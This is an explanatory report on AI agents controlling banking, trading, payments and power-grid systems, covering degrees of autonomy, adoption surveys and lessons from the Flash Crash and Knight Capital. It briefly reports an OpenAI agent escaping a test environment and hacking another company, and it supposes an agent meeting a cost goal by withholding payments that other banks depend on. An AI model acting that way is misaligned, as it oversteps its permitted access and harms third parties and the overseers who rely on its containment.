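# AI control of financial and infrastructure systems and the case for federal oversight

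## What does it mean for an AI system to control a critical system?

Banks, stock exchanges and power companies have run much of their business by computer for decades. Some are now connecting artificial intelligence to their payment systems, trading desks and control rooms, and in some cases letting it act as well as advise. In the United States, people disagree about whether the states, the federal agencies that already supervise banks and utilities, or a new federal scheme should oversee this practice. They often mean different things by "control", "critical" and "federal", so defining these terms removes some of the disagreement.

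Much of the concern is about AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out a series of actions through software tools, with limited human direction. A tool is any program the agent can operate, such as a database it can search or a channel for sending payment orders. Many agents run on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to interpret and produce language. A bank's chatbot that only answers questions about overdraft fees is not an agent, but the same model becomes one when the bank lets it look up an account, work out that a fee was wrong and refund it.

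### Four degrees of control

Engineers have long graded automation by how much it leaves to people. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank developed for remotely operated undersea equipment, and a later scale grades self-driving cars. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels for AI agents, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Four levels are enough for critical systems, where the main thing to know is whether a person stands between a decision and its effect. The AI may advise, act after approval, act while a person watches, or act alone.

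One example is a bank's task of moving cash between its accounts during the day so that none runs short when payments fall due. Another is a power-grid operator's task of keeping every transmission line within its safe limit. Standards from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) require grid operators to assess the state of their network every 30 minutes (Pacific Northwest National Laboratory [PNNL], 2024). One of their tools is contingency analysis, which simulates the loss of a line or generator and shows what would overload. If losing one line would overload another, operators usually turn one power plant down and another up.

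| Degree of control | Moving a bank's cash | Protecting a power line |
|---|---|---|
| The AI advises | Software forecasts a shortfall at 3 p.m. and suggests a transfer. A member of staff decides and enters it. | Software suggests which plant to turn down. The operator decides and gives the instruction. |
| The AI acts after approval | An agent prepares the transfer and sends it once a member of staff approves. | An agent prepares new output settings and sends them once the operator approves. |
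| The AI acts while a person watches | The agent sends transfers at once. Staff follow them on a screen and can stop the next one. | The agent changes the settings at once. The operator watches the flows and can take over. |
| The AI acts alone | The agent moves cash all night within preset limits. Staff read the log in the morning. | The agent adjusts plants all day within preset limits. The operator hears of it only if an alarm sounds. |

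An AI system has autonomous control when its decisions take effect without a person approving them first, whether it acts alone or while a person watches. Under the opposite rule, "human in the loop", a person must approve an action before it takes effect. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, uses similar terms in its June 2026 consultation draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. There, a "human on the loop" intervenes periodically or when necessary, and a "human in command" sets the limits and decides how much autonomy to allow.

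The software could be identical in all four rows of the table, which illustrates Feng and colleagues' main claim that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A very able agent has little autonomy if it must ask before every step. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, expresses a similar idea as q = Λ(D; A, S), where D is what the agent proposes, q is what reaches the market, and Λ stands for the approvals, limits and checks in between. Those checks depend on A, the agent's freedom to act without approval, and S, how well people can reconstruct its decisions and intervene. Two agents with the same D can produce very different q. The formula is more useful for separating these factors than for prediction, since Gong describes the model as stylised and has not calibrated it.

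The protection a human monitor provides depends on the task. A payment over the Federal Reserve's wire service is final once it goes through, so a person who then spots a bad transfer can only prevent later ones. A grid operator can reverse a change in a plant's output if there is time before a line trips.

Real arrangements also mix degrees of control. The FSB draft suggests requiring human approval, or sign-off by two people, for agents' transactions above a certain value, and barring agents from direct access to payment systems. In the final guidance of October 2026, the FSB told firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). Under such a rule, the same agent might send $10,000 without approval but need a signature for $10 million. It is therefore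 more useful to ask which actions an agent may take without approval, and up to what size, than whether a bank uses autonomous AI.

Any rule based on these degrees also has to account for empty approvals and for the tools an agent has. If a member of staff approves every transfer without reading it, the agent has autonomous control in practice, whatever the bank's policy says. The FSB calls this rubber-stamping, and its draft advises firms to look for it in their approval records. Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from agency, which depends partly on an agent's tools. An agent that can operate a circuit breaker may do more harm, even if it has to ask first, than an unsupervised agent that can only operate a calculator.

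The national laboratory NREL's *Control Room of the Future* project is developing a "virtual operator assistant" for power control rooms, which, judging by its name, is a system that advises. There is some pressure to go beyond advice. The American Public Power Association, summarising a NERC white paper, reports that running the grid in real time requires more and more attention and abstract reasoning from operators, and that many people are considering AI for this reason.

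### How agents differ from older automation

Autonomous control alone is not a new concern, because machines in both industries already act without human approval. A protective relay on a power line opens a breaker when the current stays above a set value for a set time, and it does so far too fast for anyone to approve the action first. A trading algorithm splits a large order into small ones and sends them on a schedule.

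The way machines arrive at their actions has changed. Gong distinguishes three generations of financial automation. The earliest systems automated rules, such as how to split an order. Machine-learning systems then automated predictions, such as the chance that a borrower defaults, and left people to decide how to act on them. Agents automate the workflow that links information to action: they gather data, interpret it, form a plan and in some cases execute it. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, drew a similar contrast in January 2026. Sheppard Mullin's *FINRA highlights supervisory risks and use cases for agentic AI* reports FINRA's observation that agents, unlike traditional automation tools, may work across several systems and data sources with varying independence.

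An engineer can write down in advance every condition under which a relay will trip, but not everything an agent might do when told to keep all accounts funded at the lowest cost. The agent might find it cheapest to delay the bank's outgoing payments until other banks have paid in, which would meet the goal but leave those banks short of funds. The Express Tribune reports that when the FSB finished its guidance, it dropped an earlier suggestion to treat agents as "synthetic employees" and warned of this sort of problem, writing that agents "may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways".

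AI systems and traditional algorithms also differ in repeatability, though people sometimes overstate the difference. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a report for the European Systemic Risk Board, point out that a traditional algorithm gives the same answer every time it runs on the same problem, while AI based on machine learning can answer the same query differently at different times. This fairly describes language models as most people use them, but it doesn't fit many older machine-learning models well. A trained fraud-scoring model, for example, normally returns the same score for the same transaction. The difference matters in practice for agents, because passing a test is weaker evidence of how an agent will behave later than it would be for a traditional algorithm.

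Firms often combine AI with older, rule-based software. FMSB's *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by a standards body whose members are market participants, describes an execution algorithm that uses AI to forecast prices and volumes but splits and schedules its orders by ordinary rules. In a smart order router, AI may itself choose the trading venue. Both systems also have fixed controls outside the AI, such as a maximum order size, that check each order before it reaches the market. FMSB concludes that AI in trading does not currently operate with full autonomy and that existing rules are a robust foundation. The members who supplied the evidence have an interest in that conclusion. The fixed controls are still a safeguard, because an order-size limit works regardless of how the model reached its decision. But they limit only one firm's exposure and do not prevent many firms from trading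 the same way within their own limits.

### Critical infrastructure and systemic risk

Critical infrastructure means systems, such as power, water, telecoms and payments, whose failure would seriously harm public safety or the economy. The American legal definition, which dates from 2001, is similar and depends on how much damage the loss of a system would do to security, the economy or public health. The system's owner and technology are irrelevant. A bank's software for sending interbank payments may qualify, but its software for writing advertisements does not.

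Systemic risk is the risk that a failure spreads until a whole system stops working. Suppose a bank's AI misjudges borrowers and lends too cheaply to people who cannot repay. The bank's shareholders bear the loss, but the failure stays within that bank, and other banks can still lend to good borrowers.

Suppose the agent that moves the bank's cash starts holding back outgoing payments. Other banks were counting on that money to make their own payments, so they hold back too, and by the afternoon financially sound firms cannot pay their bills. The software fault may be smaller than the one in the lending model, but it spreads because the agent controls payments that other banks depend on.

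Cecchetti and colleagues list five usual sources of systemic risk in finance. Three arise between firms, when they hold the same exposures, when they owe each other money, or when one of them provides a service that nobody else can supply in time. The other two arise within a firm, when it borrows heavily or funds slow-to-sell assets with money that lenders can withdraw quickly. The lending example could easily change category. If fifty banks bought the same faulty model, they would share an exposure, and the loss would no longer be confined to one firm.

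Failures can also spread from one sector to another. Cecchetti and colleagues give the hypothetical example of an AI system that controls an energy grid or telecom network. If it failed, it could paralyse digital payments and trading platforms and quickly cause a financial crisis. This complicates oversight because bank supervisors have no say over how a power company runs its control room.

### Four meanings of federal oversight

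The US Constitution gives the federal government specific powers, including power over commerce between the states, and leaves the rest to the states. A valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. In practice, both levels of government regulate most critical sectors. A bank can get its charter from a federal agency or a state. Federal regulators oversee wholesale electricity sales and most interstate transmission, while states oversee retail supply. States are the main regulators of insurance.

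A call to "federalise" the oversight of AI in these sectors can mean at least four things:

- A federal floor is a national minimum standard that leaves states free to require more. Drinking water works this way: the Environmental Protection Agency sets limits on contaminants, and states may set stricter ones.
- Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. Since 1978, for instance, federal law has barred states from regulating airlines' prices, routes and services.
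- Licensing means that an activity may not begin until a public authority has approved it. Nobody may operate a nuclear power plant in the United States without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.
- A self-regulatory organisation is an industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules under a government agency's supervision. FINRA does this for brokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission, and NERC does something close to it for the grid under the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission.

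A federal floor and preemption both deal with what happens to state law. Licensing determines when oversight takes place, and a self-regulatory organisation determines who carries it out, so a single scheme can combine several of these approaches. In nuclear power, for example, the federal government licenses the plants and has displaced state rules on radiation safety, but states can still refuse a new plant on economic grounds.

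Congress could also preempt state regulation of some use of AI while putting little or no federal regulation in its place. People who want strict national licensing and people who want fewer rules of any kind might therefore both say they favour "a single federal standard". This difference matters when reading the bills before Congress, which are discussed later.

### Rules for developers and rules for deployers

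The remaining distinction is between developers, who build AI models, and deployers, who put them to use, for example by connecting them to a bank's payment system or a utility's pumps. A rule for developers might require tests before the release of a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), while a rule for deployers might require a person to approve any command that opens a breaker, whichever model issued it.

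Financial supervisors mostly oversee the firms that deploy AI. Cecchetti and colleagues note that the main AI developers are outside financial supervisors' authority, and that financial regulation covers the uses of AI, not the technology itself. The FSB likewise addresses its non-binding practices to financial institutions, advising them to investigate their AI suppliers and secure oversight through contracts.

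There is a good case for starting with deployers. FMSB argues that the risk of AI in trading comes more from the scope and complexity of the task than from the technique, and a developer often cannot know what task a customer has in mind. Testing frontier models would also miss a modest, specialised model that controls a large system. But deployers usually cannot inspect the models they buy, and if hundreds of firms use one model with a hidden flaw, it is easier to correct the flaw once at the source. Some harm also occurs before any bank or utility is involved, and approval rules at banks would not prevent it. In July 2026, The Express Tribune reports, an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face.

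Some proposals fall between the two. Feng and colleagues suggest "autonomy certificates", which an outside body would issue to an agent's developer to describe how independently the agent behaves. Such a certificate only informs the deployer, but it would become a licence if the law banned running the agent without one.

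## How much control do AI systems have today?

Most AI in banks, trading firms and utilities still advises people or does office work. AI that acts without approval usually handles a narrow task within fixed limits, and some of that automation predates the current interest in agents. The evidence is better for finance than for infrastructure. Even in finance, the best-known figures are counts of firms that have tried AI agents, and they provide little information about what those firms let the agents do.

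### Adoption surveys in finance

*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, found active adoption of agentic AI at 52% of the financial firms surveyed. News outlets have repeated the figure, including Reuters in *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*.

The 52% of surveyed firms counted as adopting agentic AI included those still running trials. Of all firms surveyed, 29% were piloting agents and 23% had reached one of two later stages, "scaling" or "transforming". The university's own summary, Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026), describes the 52% as "experimenting" with agentic AI, which is a fairer word for the total. The 23% is close to the result of a survey by the chipmaker NVIDIA, cited by the Cambridge researchers, which found that 21%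 of financial institutions had put agents into production.

The Cambridge researchers received answers from 352 firms: 203 fintechs (technology-based financial companies) and 149 traditional institutions such as banks and insurers. They recruited firms through partner organisations, direct contact and LinkedIn between October 2025 and January 2026, and the firms assessed themselves. Only 56 operated in North America and only 19 had more than 50,000 staff, so the survey is a weak guide to large American banks. Firms keen on AI were probably more likely to answer, as the researchers acknowledge, which would raise the 52% figure. But the sample also leans towards smaller firms, which would lower it, because 47% of firms with fewer than 50 staff reported using agents, compared with 57% of larger firms.

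Even a perfect sample would not show how much control AI systems have, because the stages measure how far a technology has spread inside a firm. An agent that drafts memos for every department of a bank could count as more advanced than one that moves money for a single desk. The uses firms reported suggest that AI is mainly used for office work. Across all kinds of AI, 273 firms were at least piloting uses in process automation, but only 76 in treasury work, which keeps a bank's accounts funded.

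ESMA's *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026), a survey by the European Union's securities regulator, came closer to measuring control. Firms described 836 uses of AI, nearly half of them still in development or experiment. Of the total, 17% were agentic, which ESMA defines as a language model with access to tools. About 42 uses (5%) were highly autonomous, with a "human out of the loop". Most of these were not agentic, since only about 14 of the agentic uses (10%) were highly autonomous. Only ten of the 836 uses involved algorithmic trading and three high-frequency trading, compared with 86 chatbots.

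Small firms dominate ESMA's sample. Portugal and Malta supplied 319 of the 728 responses, and Germany supplied 10. Among large firms, 96% used AI or planned to, while 65% of firms with ten or fewer staff reported no use. A survey of Europe's biggest banks and trading firms might therefore find much wider use of AI.

Britain's newest published survey is *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (November 2024), which the Bank of England ran with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The 118 firms that answered reported that 55% of their uses of AI involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. They rated 16% of uses as highly material, meaning important to the firm's business and finances. These totals are separate, so they don't show whether the few fully autonomous systems handled important decisions. The survey also predates most of the recent growth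 in AI agents. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* says the Bank and the FCA are working on an update.

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, gives a much higher estimate. In June 2026, it found that 62% of financial firms had deployed AI agents and that 93% of those firms gave the agents autonomy, according to CIO Dive. This figure isn't directly comparable with ESMA's 10%, because the Alliance counted firms and ESMA counted uses of AI. If a bank runs twenty agents and lets only one act unsupervised, to reset staff passwords, the bank counts as a firm that grants autonomy, but only one of its twenty uses counts as autonomous. The two surveys may also have defined autonomy differently. Counting uses is the better way to judge how much control AI has, although it still gives a password tool the same weight as a trading system.

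### Claims about agentic banks

In *An agentic bank?*, an article for the trade publication Risk.net, Alexander and Xiao (2026) advise treating claims of AI adoption skeptically because there is no clear definition of adoption and no clear way to gauge the return on investment. The Cambridge survey supports the second point. In it, 55% of firms found it hard to measure the value of AI, as did 76% of those with more than 5,000 staff. Only 14% regarded AI as transformational for their strategy.

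Loose definitions of AI agents are easy to find. PYMNTS's *51% of Banks Piloting AI Agents to Boost Productivity* (2026) uses "AI agents" in its headline but "digital assistants" in its summary, and the 51% figure covers pilots. Academic writing can also blur the line between prototypes and systems in use. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Aldridge, An and colleagues, 2026) uses the present tense to describe agents that rebalance investment portfolios as market conditions change. But it is a review of research papers, and a prototype that trades well in a paper is not evidence that a pension fund has given AI control of its portfolio.

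The British trade body techUK takes the opposite view. Its *Agents of Change* (2026) describes its examples, which include agentic fraud detection in contact centres, as production systems embedded in live operations rather than pilots. techUK represents technology companies, many of which sell such systems, but there is no need to doubt its description, because a live system can still have little control. A fraud agent in production might only advise, by warning the employee who is on the phone to a customer, or it might act, by freezing the customer's account.

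### Trading

Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) said in the speech *Agents of change* that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks, such as research, but that this could change quickly. Breeden cited FMSB's review of AI in trading.

FMSB's review concludes that no trading AI is fully autonomous. Many early uses are support tools that advise people or prepare work for them, such as software that writes research reports or turns a client's chat message into a draft trade. Practitioners most often mention using AI as an input to rule-based software. They less often mention systems in which AI makes part of the trading decision, such as smart order routers, though FMSB notes that many of these were already running at scale before the recent advances in AI.

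An AI order router of that kind chooses a venue while a person watches, but the choice takes effect too quickly for anyone to approve it first. When FMSB writes that such systems lack full autonomy, it means that traders supervise them and can step in. If autonomous control means acting without a person's prior approval, these systems already have it over a small decision.

FMSB also illustrates how a currency dealer could combine these pieces. A language model reads news and central bank documents and reduces them to a signal. Other models combine the signal with market data to forecast prices and client demand. Another program, trained by trial and error, adjusts the prices offered to clients and decides how to execute trades. Ordinary software then enforces limits on size, price and total position. The language model is several steps from the market, partly because it is too slow to be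 closer. As far as FMSB knows, no firm currently uses generative AI directly in trading.

Aberdeen Investments is a real example of a similar division of labour. At a conference covered in The DESK's *ICMA 2026* (2026), its head of investment execution, Louise Drummond, said the firm adopted "no-touch" trading, in which no trader handles the order, in 2023, mainly for low-value trades and index-tracking funds. Aberdeen then used AI to analyse the results, and it has built agents that can read the firm's data and policies to take over laborious tasks. On this account, the older automation carries out trades, while the newer AI mostly helps people study the results.

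Firms may be understating their work, which would bias the evidence in the opposite direction from the claims about agentic banks. Barnes (2026) reports in *FILS US 2026* that participants preparing for a trading conference in Boston described live use in core investment and trading work as limited, and one answered "not yet" when asked about it. But Barnes suspects that firms are building more than they say on panels, and a firm with a profitable trading system has good reason to keep quiet. *AI in capital markets*, from the Dutch markets regulator AFM, also treats large-scale deployment of AI trading agents as still to come.

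*AI could shrink trader roles*, another Risk.net article, reports that some heads of markets are considering further automation and see hedging, the management of risk positions and bond trading as suitable for it. One wondered about replacing ten traders with eight agents, an AI engineer and a risk manager. One person would then supervise eight agents and probably could not approve each trade.

### Payments

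When people shop with an AI agent, the agent mostly makes recommendations and the person still pays. Breeden says this was true for both consumers and merchants in June 2026, but that technology firms, payment systems and merchants are working to automate payment. A customer could then tell an agent to keep the fridge stocked and never see the individual payments. The Bank of England is helping to design Britain's next retail payment system to handle such purchases.

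This would move agents from advising to acting alone in a single step. The agent belongs to the customer or to a technology company, so a bank's rule that staff must approve transfers by its own agents would not apply. Pape (2026) reports in *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* that two industry leaders think banks' fraud and identity controls were not built for software acting as the customer. When a bank sees an unusual purchase at 3 a.m., it now checks whether the card was stolen. It would also have to check whether the agent misunderstood its owner, who may be asleep.

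Banks already use AI agents for fraud detection, customer service and back-office functions, Reuters reports, citing the FSB's June 2026 draft. Fraud detection probably affects payments most directly, since a false alarm can stop a legitimate one. Blocking a payment is a much smaller power than deciding when a bank sends money to other banks.

### Power, water, telecoms and nuclear plants

Individual deployments in infrastructure show what kinds of control exist but not how common each kind is. Descriptions of these deployments usually come from the operator or the vendor, so they are better evidence of a system's purpose than of how well it works.

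Control rooms of large power grids mostly use AI to advise human operators. In July 2025, California's grid operator, CAISO, was preparing to pilot Genie, a generative AI program from the software company OATI. CAISO's engineers had been reading reports of planned outages and entering them into software that calculates the effect on the power supply. In the pilot, Genie would do the reading and analysis and the engineers would still make the decisions, although software of this type could later make some decisions itself. PJM, the largest American grid operator, announced a project with Google in April 2025 to speed up applications to connect new power plants, which is planning work and does not involve real-time control.

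AI has more control over equipment at the edges of the grid, such as large batteries. Tesla's Autobidder software decides when a battery should charge or discharge, bids into the electricity market and operates the battery accordingly. The Hornsdale Power Reserve in South Australia has used it. The Australian market sets a new price every five minutes, which leaves little time for a person to approve each bid, so the owner sets limits and monitors the software.

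The best-known nuclear example involves very little control. Pacific Gas and Electric announced in late 2024 that it would install Neutron Enterprise, a generative AI tool from the start-up Atomic Canyon, at its Diablo Canyon plant in California. The tool searches and summarises the plant's technical documents but does not operate the reactor. A wrong answer could still mislead an engineer, but it would affect the plant only if the engineer acted on it.

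Telecom companies have gone further. Mobile networks have adjusted some of their own settings automatically for years, for example to balance traffic between neighbouring masts. In 2025 Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud announced RAN Guardian, an agent meant to detect, report and correct faults in the radio part of the network. If it works as the companies describe, it can act on the network itself, though how much it can do alone depends on which corrections still need an engineer's approval.

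Water companies use software both to advise staff and to control equipment directly. Wessex Water, in England, has used machine-learning software from StormHarvester that predicts how full a sewer should be, given the rain, and alerts staff when the actual level suggests a blockage. A crew then decides what to do. Some Dutch drinking-water companies have long used software that forecasts demand and sets a plant's output automatically. This software is older and simpler than AI agents but has more control than most of them.

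The control given to an AI system can grow over time, as it did in Google's data centres. In 2016, an AI system recommended cooling settings and staff applied them. By 2018, Google had let the AI apply the settings directly under staff supervision, partly because carrying out its recommendations took operators too much effort. The change did not require altering the physical plant. A grid operator that finds its AI adviser reliable and its staff overworked could be tempted to do the same, with much more at stake.

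### Missing measurements

Financial supervisors admit that they lack much of the data they need to monitor AI. FSB (2025) found that authorities' monitoring was at an early stage, with gaps in the data and no standard way to classify AI systems. Insurance Journal's *AI’s Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025) quotes the FSB's warning that dependence on outside suppliers and correlations between markets are "particularly difficult to monitor". According to the law firm A&O Shearman's summary, *FSB publishes report on monitoring AI adoption and related vulnerabilities* (2025), the same FSB report also found it difficult to assess how critical an AI service is to the firm that uses it.

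Surveys give a decent picture of who supplies the models, but not of how much the models control. In the Cambridge survey, 76% of financial firms used OpenAI's models, 57% Google's and 35% Anthropic's, and many used more than one. The Bank of England found that the top three model providers made up 44% of all those that firms named, up from 18% in 2022. In these figures, a bank that uses a model to summarise meetings counts the same as one that uses it to release payments, though only the second could disrupt other banks.

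Systemic risk depends on how many firms rely on the same model for consequential actions, because that determines how many a single fault could affect. To measure this, a supervisor would need to know which version of which model each firm runs, what the model may do without approval, and up to what amount. The surveys do not combine these facts, and some firms may not have them. In the Bank of England's survey, 46% of firms reported only a partial understanding of the AI they used, largely because other companies had built it. Respondents also expected the risk from "hidden" models, which arrive inside software bought for another purpose, to be among those that would grow most over the following three years. A bank could therefore answer honestly about the AI it has chosen and still omit a model that its payment software depends on.

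## What followed earlier failures of automated markets and power grids?

American regulators dealt with failures of automation long before AI agents existed. Three cases are especially well documented: the stock market's Flash Crash of May 2010, Knight Capital's trading losses of August 2012, and the blackout of August 2003. In all three, the software followed rules that programmers had written rather than using modern AI, and investigators could eventually read those rules and work out what had gone wrong. The cases are still useful here because small faults got past the people watching for them, and Congress and federal agencies then tried to prevent a repeat, with widely varying results.

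### The Flash Crash of May 2010

Share prices were already falling on May 6, 2010, because investors were worried about government debt in Europe. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. An E-mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The company used an algorithm instructed to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

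High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first, then resold them, often to each other. This raised the trading volume without adding buyers who wanted to keep the contracts. The algorithm responded to the higher volume by sending more sell orders, as CNNMoney (2010) reported from the official findings. For example, if 100,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the algorithm sells 9,000 in the next. If traders passing contracts back and forth push the volume to 200,000, it sells 18,000, although there are no more real buyers than before.

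The official account comes from staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the stock market, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures. The CFTC lists their reports under the title *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Gregg Berman, an SEC adviser who worked on the inquiry, described the evidence in a speech, *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010). In the morning, there were standing offers to buy about 100,000 E-mini contracts. That number fell below 50,000 by mid-afternoon, to 15,000 by 2:40, and to around 1,000 about four minutes later. The price fell 5% in five minutes. It began to recover after the futures exchange's software paused trading for five seconds.

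A separate crisis hit individual shares a few minutes later. Procter & Gamble fell 36% within minutes, and some shares traded for a penny. The firms that investigators interviewed mostly said they had stopped trading on purpose, either because prices were moving so fast that they suspected bad data or because they had hit their internal limits on risk and losses. The investigators had expected to hear about technical problems in the links between exchanges. Each firm had a sensible reason to stop, but together they removed so many buyers that, as Berman noted, nobody in the market came up with $25 million to buy Procter & Gamble at a 23% discount.

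It is less clear how much blame the fund's order deserves. It made up only 1.3% of the E-mini contracts traded that day, and about half of it went through after the price had started to rise again. Berman argues that the order did its damage by changing how other traders behaved, so its trades need not line up with every move in the price. In 2015 the Justice Department also charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large automated orders he meant to cancel, a practice known as "spoofing". He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing the next year. Sarao's orders may have contributed to the crash, but the charges don't explain why the other buyers left.

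The Dow Jones index lost nearly 1,000 points at its worst, which briefly wiped out about $1 trillion of market value, according to CNNMoney. Most of that value returned within the hour, so the $1 trillion figure overstates the cost. Exchanges cancelled nearly 21,000 trades as erroneous, the Associated Press reported. The lasting losses fell on people who sold near the bottom and whose trades were not cancelled.

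The first federal response came within weeks, when the SEC approved a trial of circuit breakers for individual shares. These paused trading for any covered share that moved 10% or more in five minutes. By October 2010 they had paused trading in about a dozen shares, and Berman called the trial a success but conceded that it treated the symptom. (How well circuit breakers work in a wider panic is a separate question.) In 2013 exchanges began replacing the circuit breakers with price bands that block trades outside a set range.

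The other main response, a single database of all orders called the Consolidated Audit Trail, took far longer. The SEC pressed for it because investigators had needed three months to assemble share-trading records that every exchange kept differently. Berman said that if the database had existed in May, the speech could have come months earlier. The SEC adopted the requirement in 2012, but brokers only began reporting in 2020. By the mid-2020s the database cost roughly $200 million a year to run, several times what the exchanges had forecast in 2016. It is valuable to regulators for reconstructing a crash, but it does nothing to stop one while it is happening.

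An AI agent could repeat the fund's mistake, since a person can give an incomplete goal to an agent as easily as to an algorithm. An agent that also reads the news and the price might notice that the market was collapsing and slow down. But the behaviour of the other firms suggests that this wouldn't be enough. If every firm's agent reacts to strange prices by withdrawing, the market can still run out of buyers. Investigators would also find it harder to establish why each agent withdrew than they did in 2010, when they could ask which limit a program had hit.

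### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in listed American shares. On August 1, 2012, it lost more than $460 million because a technician had failed to copy software onto one computer. The fullest account is the SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

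The fault built up over nine years:

1. Knight's order router, SMARS, took a customer's order and split it into smaller "child" orders, which it sent to exchanges. One of its functions, Power Peg, counted the shares bought or sold so far and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. Knight ceased using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program. Nobody tested whether Power Peg would still know when to stop.
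3. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched on Power Peg.
4. A technician installed the new code on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last. Knight had no rule that a second person should check.

When the market opened at 9:30 a.m., seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth read the flag the old way and started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders after it filled the customer's order. From 212 customer orders it produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Within about 45 minutes Knight had bought $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owed another $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning.

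Knight's staff had several chances to catch the problem. From 8:01 a.m. an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled", but the emails were not designed as alerts and staff did not generally read them. Senior employees saw the positions building at the open, but their monitoring screen did not show the limits, gave no automatic warnings and lagged when trading was heavy. The unwanted shares were accumulating in an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing connected that limit to the router. Then the technicians, working on the live system, removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which made things worse because those servers began running Power Peg too.

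Knight nearly collapsed within days. It survived on $400 million from a group of investors and merged with a rival the following year. The error also affected other traders. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume, so some investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have and others got better ones. But the failure was not systemic, since no other large firm failed and the market kept working.

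### A rule that Knight was already breaking

A federal rule against this kind of accident was already in force when Knight failed. The SEC adopted the Market Access Rule in November 2010, and most of it applied from July 2011. It requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to have automatic controls that block erroneous orders, duplicate orders, and orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit for a customer or the firm. The broker must review the controls every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

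Knight's compliance staff had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule. According to the SEC, the review mostly listed Knight's controls and confirmed that they worked. It did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned after an order had passed all the earlier checks. Knight had received a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk kept using test data after a weekend drill and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that desk's system but did not look for similar weaknesses elsewhere. The chief executive's certificate in March 2012 stated only that Knight had "processes" for complying, a drafting error that nobody noticed.

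Knight paid a $12 million penalty in October 2013, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was far smaller than the firm's $460 million trading loss. A firm that had not checked its software to avoid losing that much would hardly have done so to avoid a $12 million fine, so the rule's value depends mainly on whether it makes firms install the controls before a failure.

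The rule's record is mixed. It ended "naked access", in which brokers let customers send orders to exchanges with no checks. But later cases show that a firm could have the required controls and still get little protection from them. In August 2013 Goldman Sachs sent about 16,000 mispriced options orders after an employee violated the firm's written policy by lifting automatic blocks. Merrill Lynch set one limit at 5 million shares per order for a stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day. The SEC blamed Merrill's weak controls for at least 15 market disruptions between late 2012 and mid-2014. Both firms paid penalties. None of these errors caused a loss close to Knight's, which is some evidence that controls improved, though a loss of that size was very unusual before the rule too.

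Firms' spending on these controls is hard to separate from the rest of their technology budgets, but the measures missing at Knight would have been cheap. The SEC concluded that a written procedure for double-checking the installation could have prevented the event.

The controls in the Market Access Rule, like other fixed limits on orders, would work much the same way on an AI agent. A double-check by a second technician would help less. Knight's fault was a difference between eight servers that should have been identical, which a second technician could have seen, but an agent can run the right version on every server and still do something its owner did not expect.

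### Regulation SCI and Regulation AT

The SEC's next rule, adopted in November 2014, was Regulation SCI (for "systems compliance and integrity"). It covers stock exchanges, clearing houses, the largest private trading venues and the services that publish prices. These organizations must test their systems, keep backups, review their technology every year and notify the SEC immediately of any serious malfunction, with a written report within 24 hours. The SEC adopted the rule partly because of Knight's failure and several breakdowns at exchanges, but the rule doesn't apply to ordinary brokers, so it would not have covered Knight. The SEC proposed extending it to the largest brokers in 2023 and dropped the proposal in June 2025.

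Regulation SCI gave the SEC information and a basis for penalties. In 2018 the New York Stock Exchange and two sister exchanges paid $14 million in a settlement that included the first charge under the rule. The rule has not eliminated simple mistakes. In January 2023 staff at the New York Stock Exchange left a backup system running overnight, and the next morning the exchange opened many stocks without their usual opening auction. Prices swung wildly, and the exchange cancelled thousands of trades. As at Knight, a person had left one computer in the wrong state, but the exchange fixed the error the same day and could undo much of the harm.

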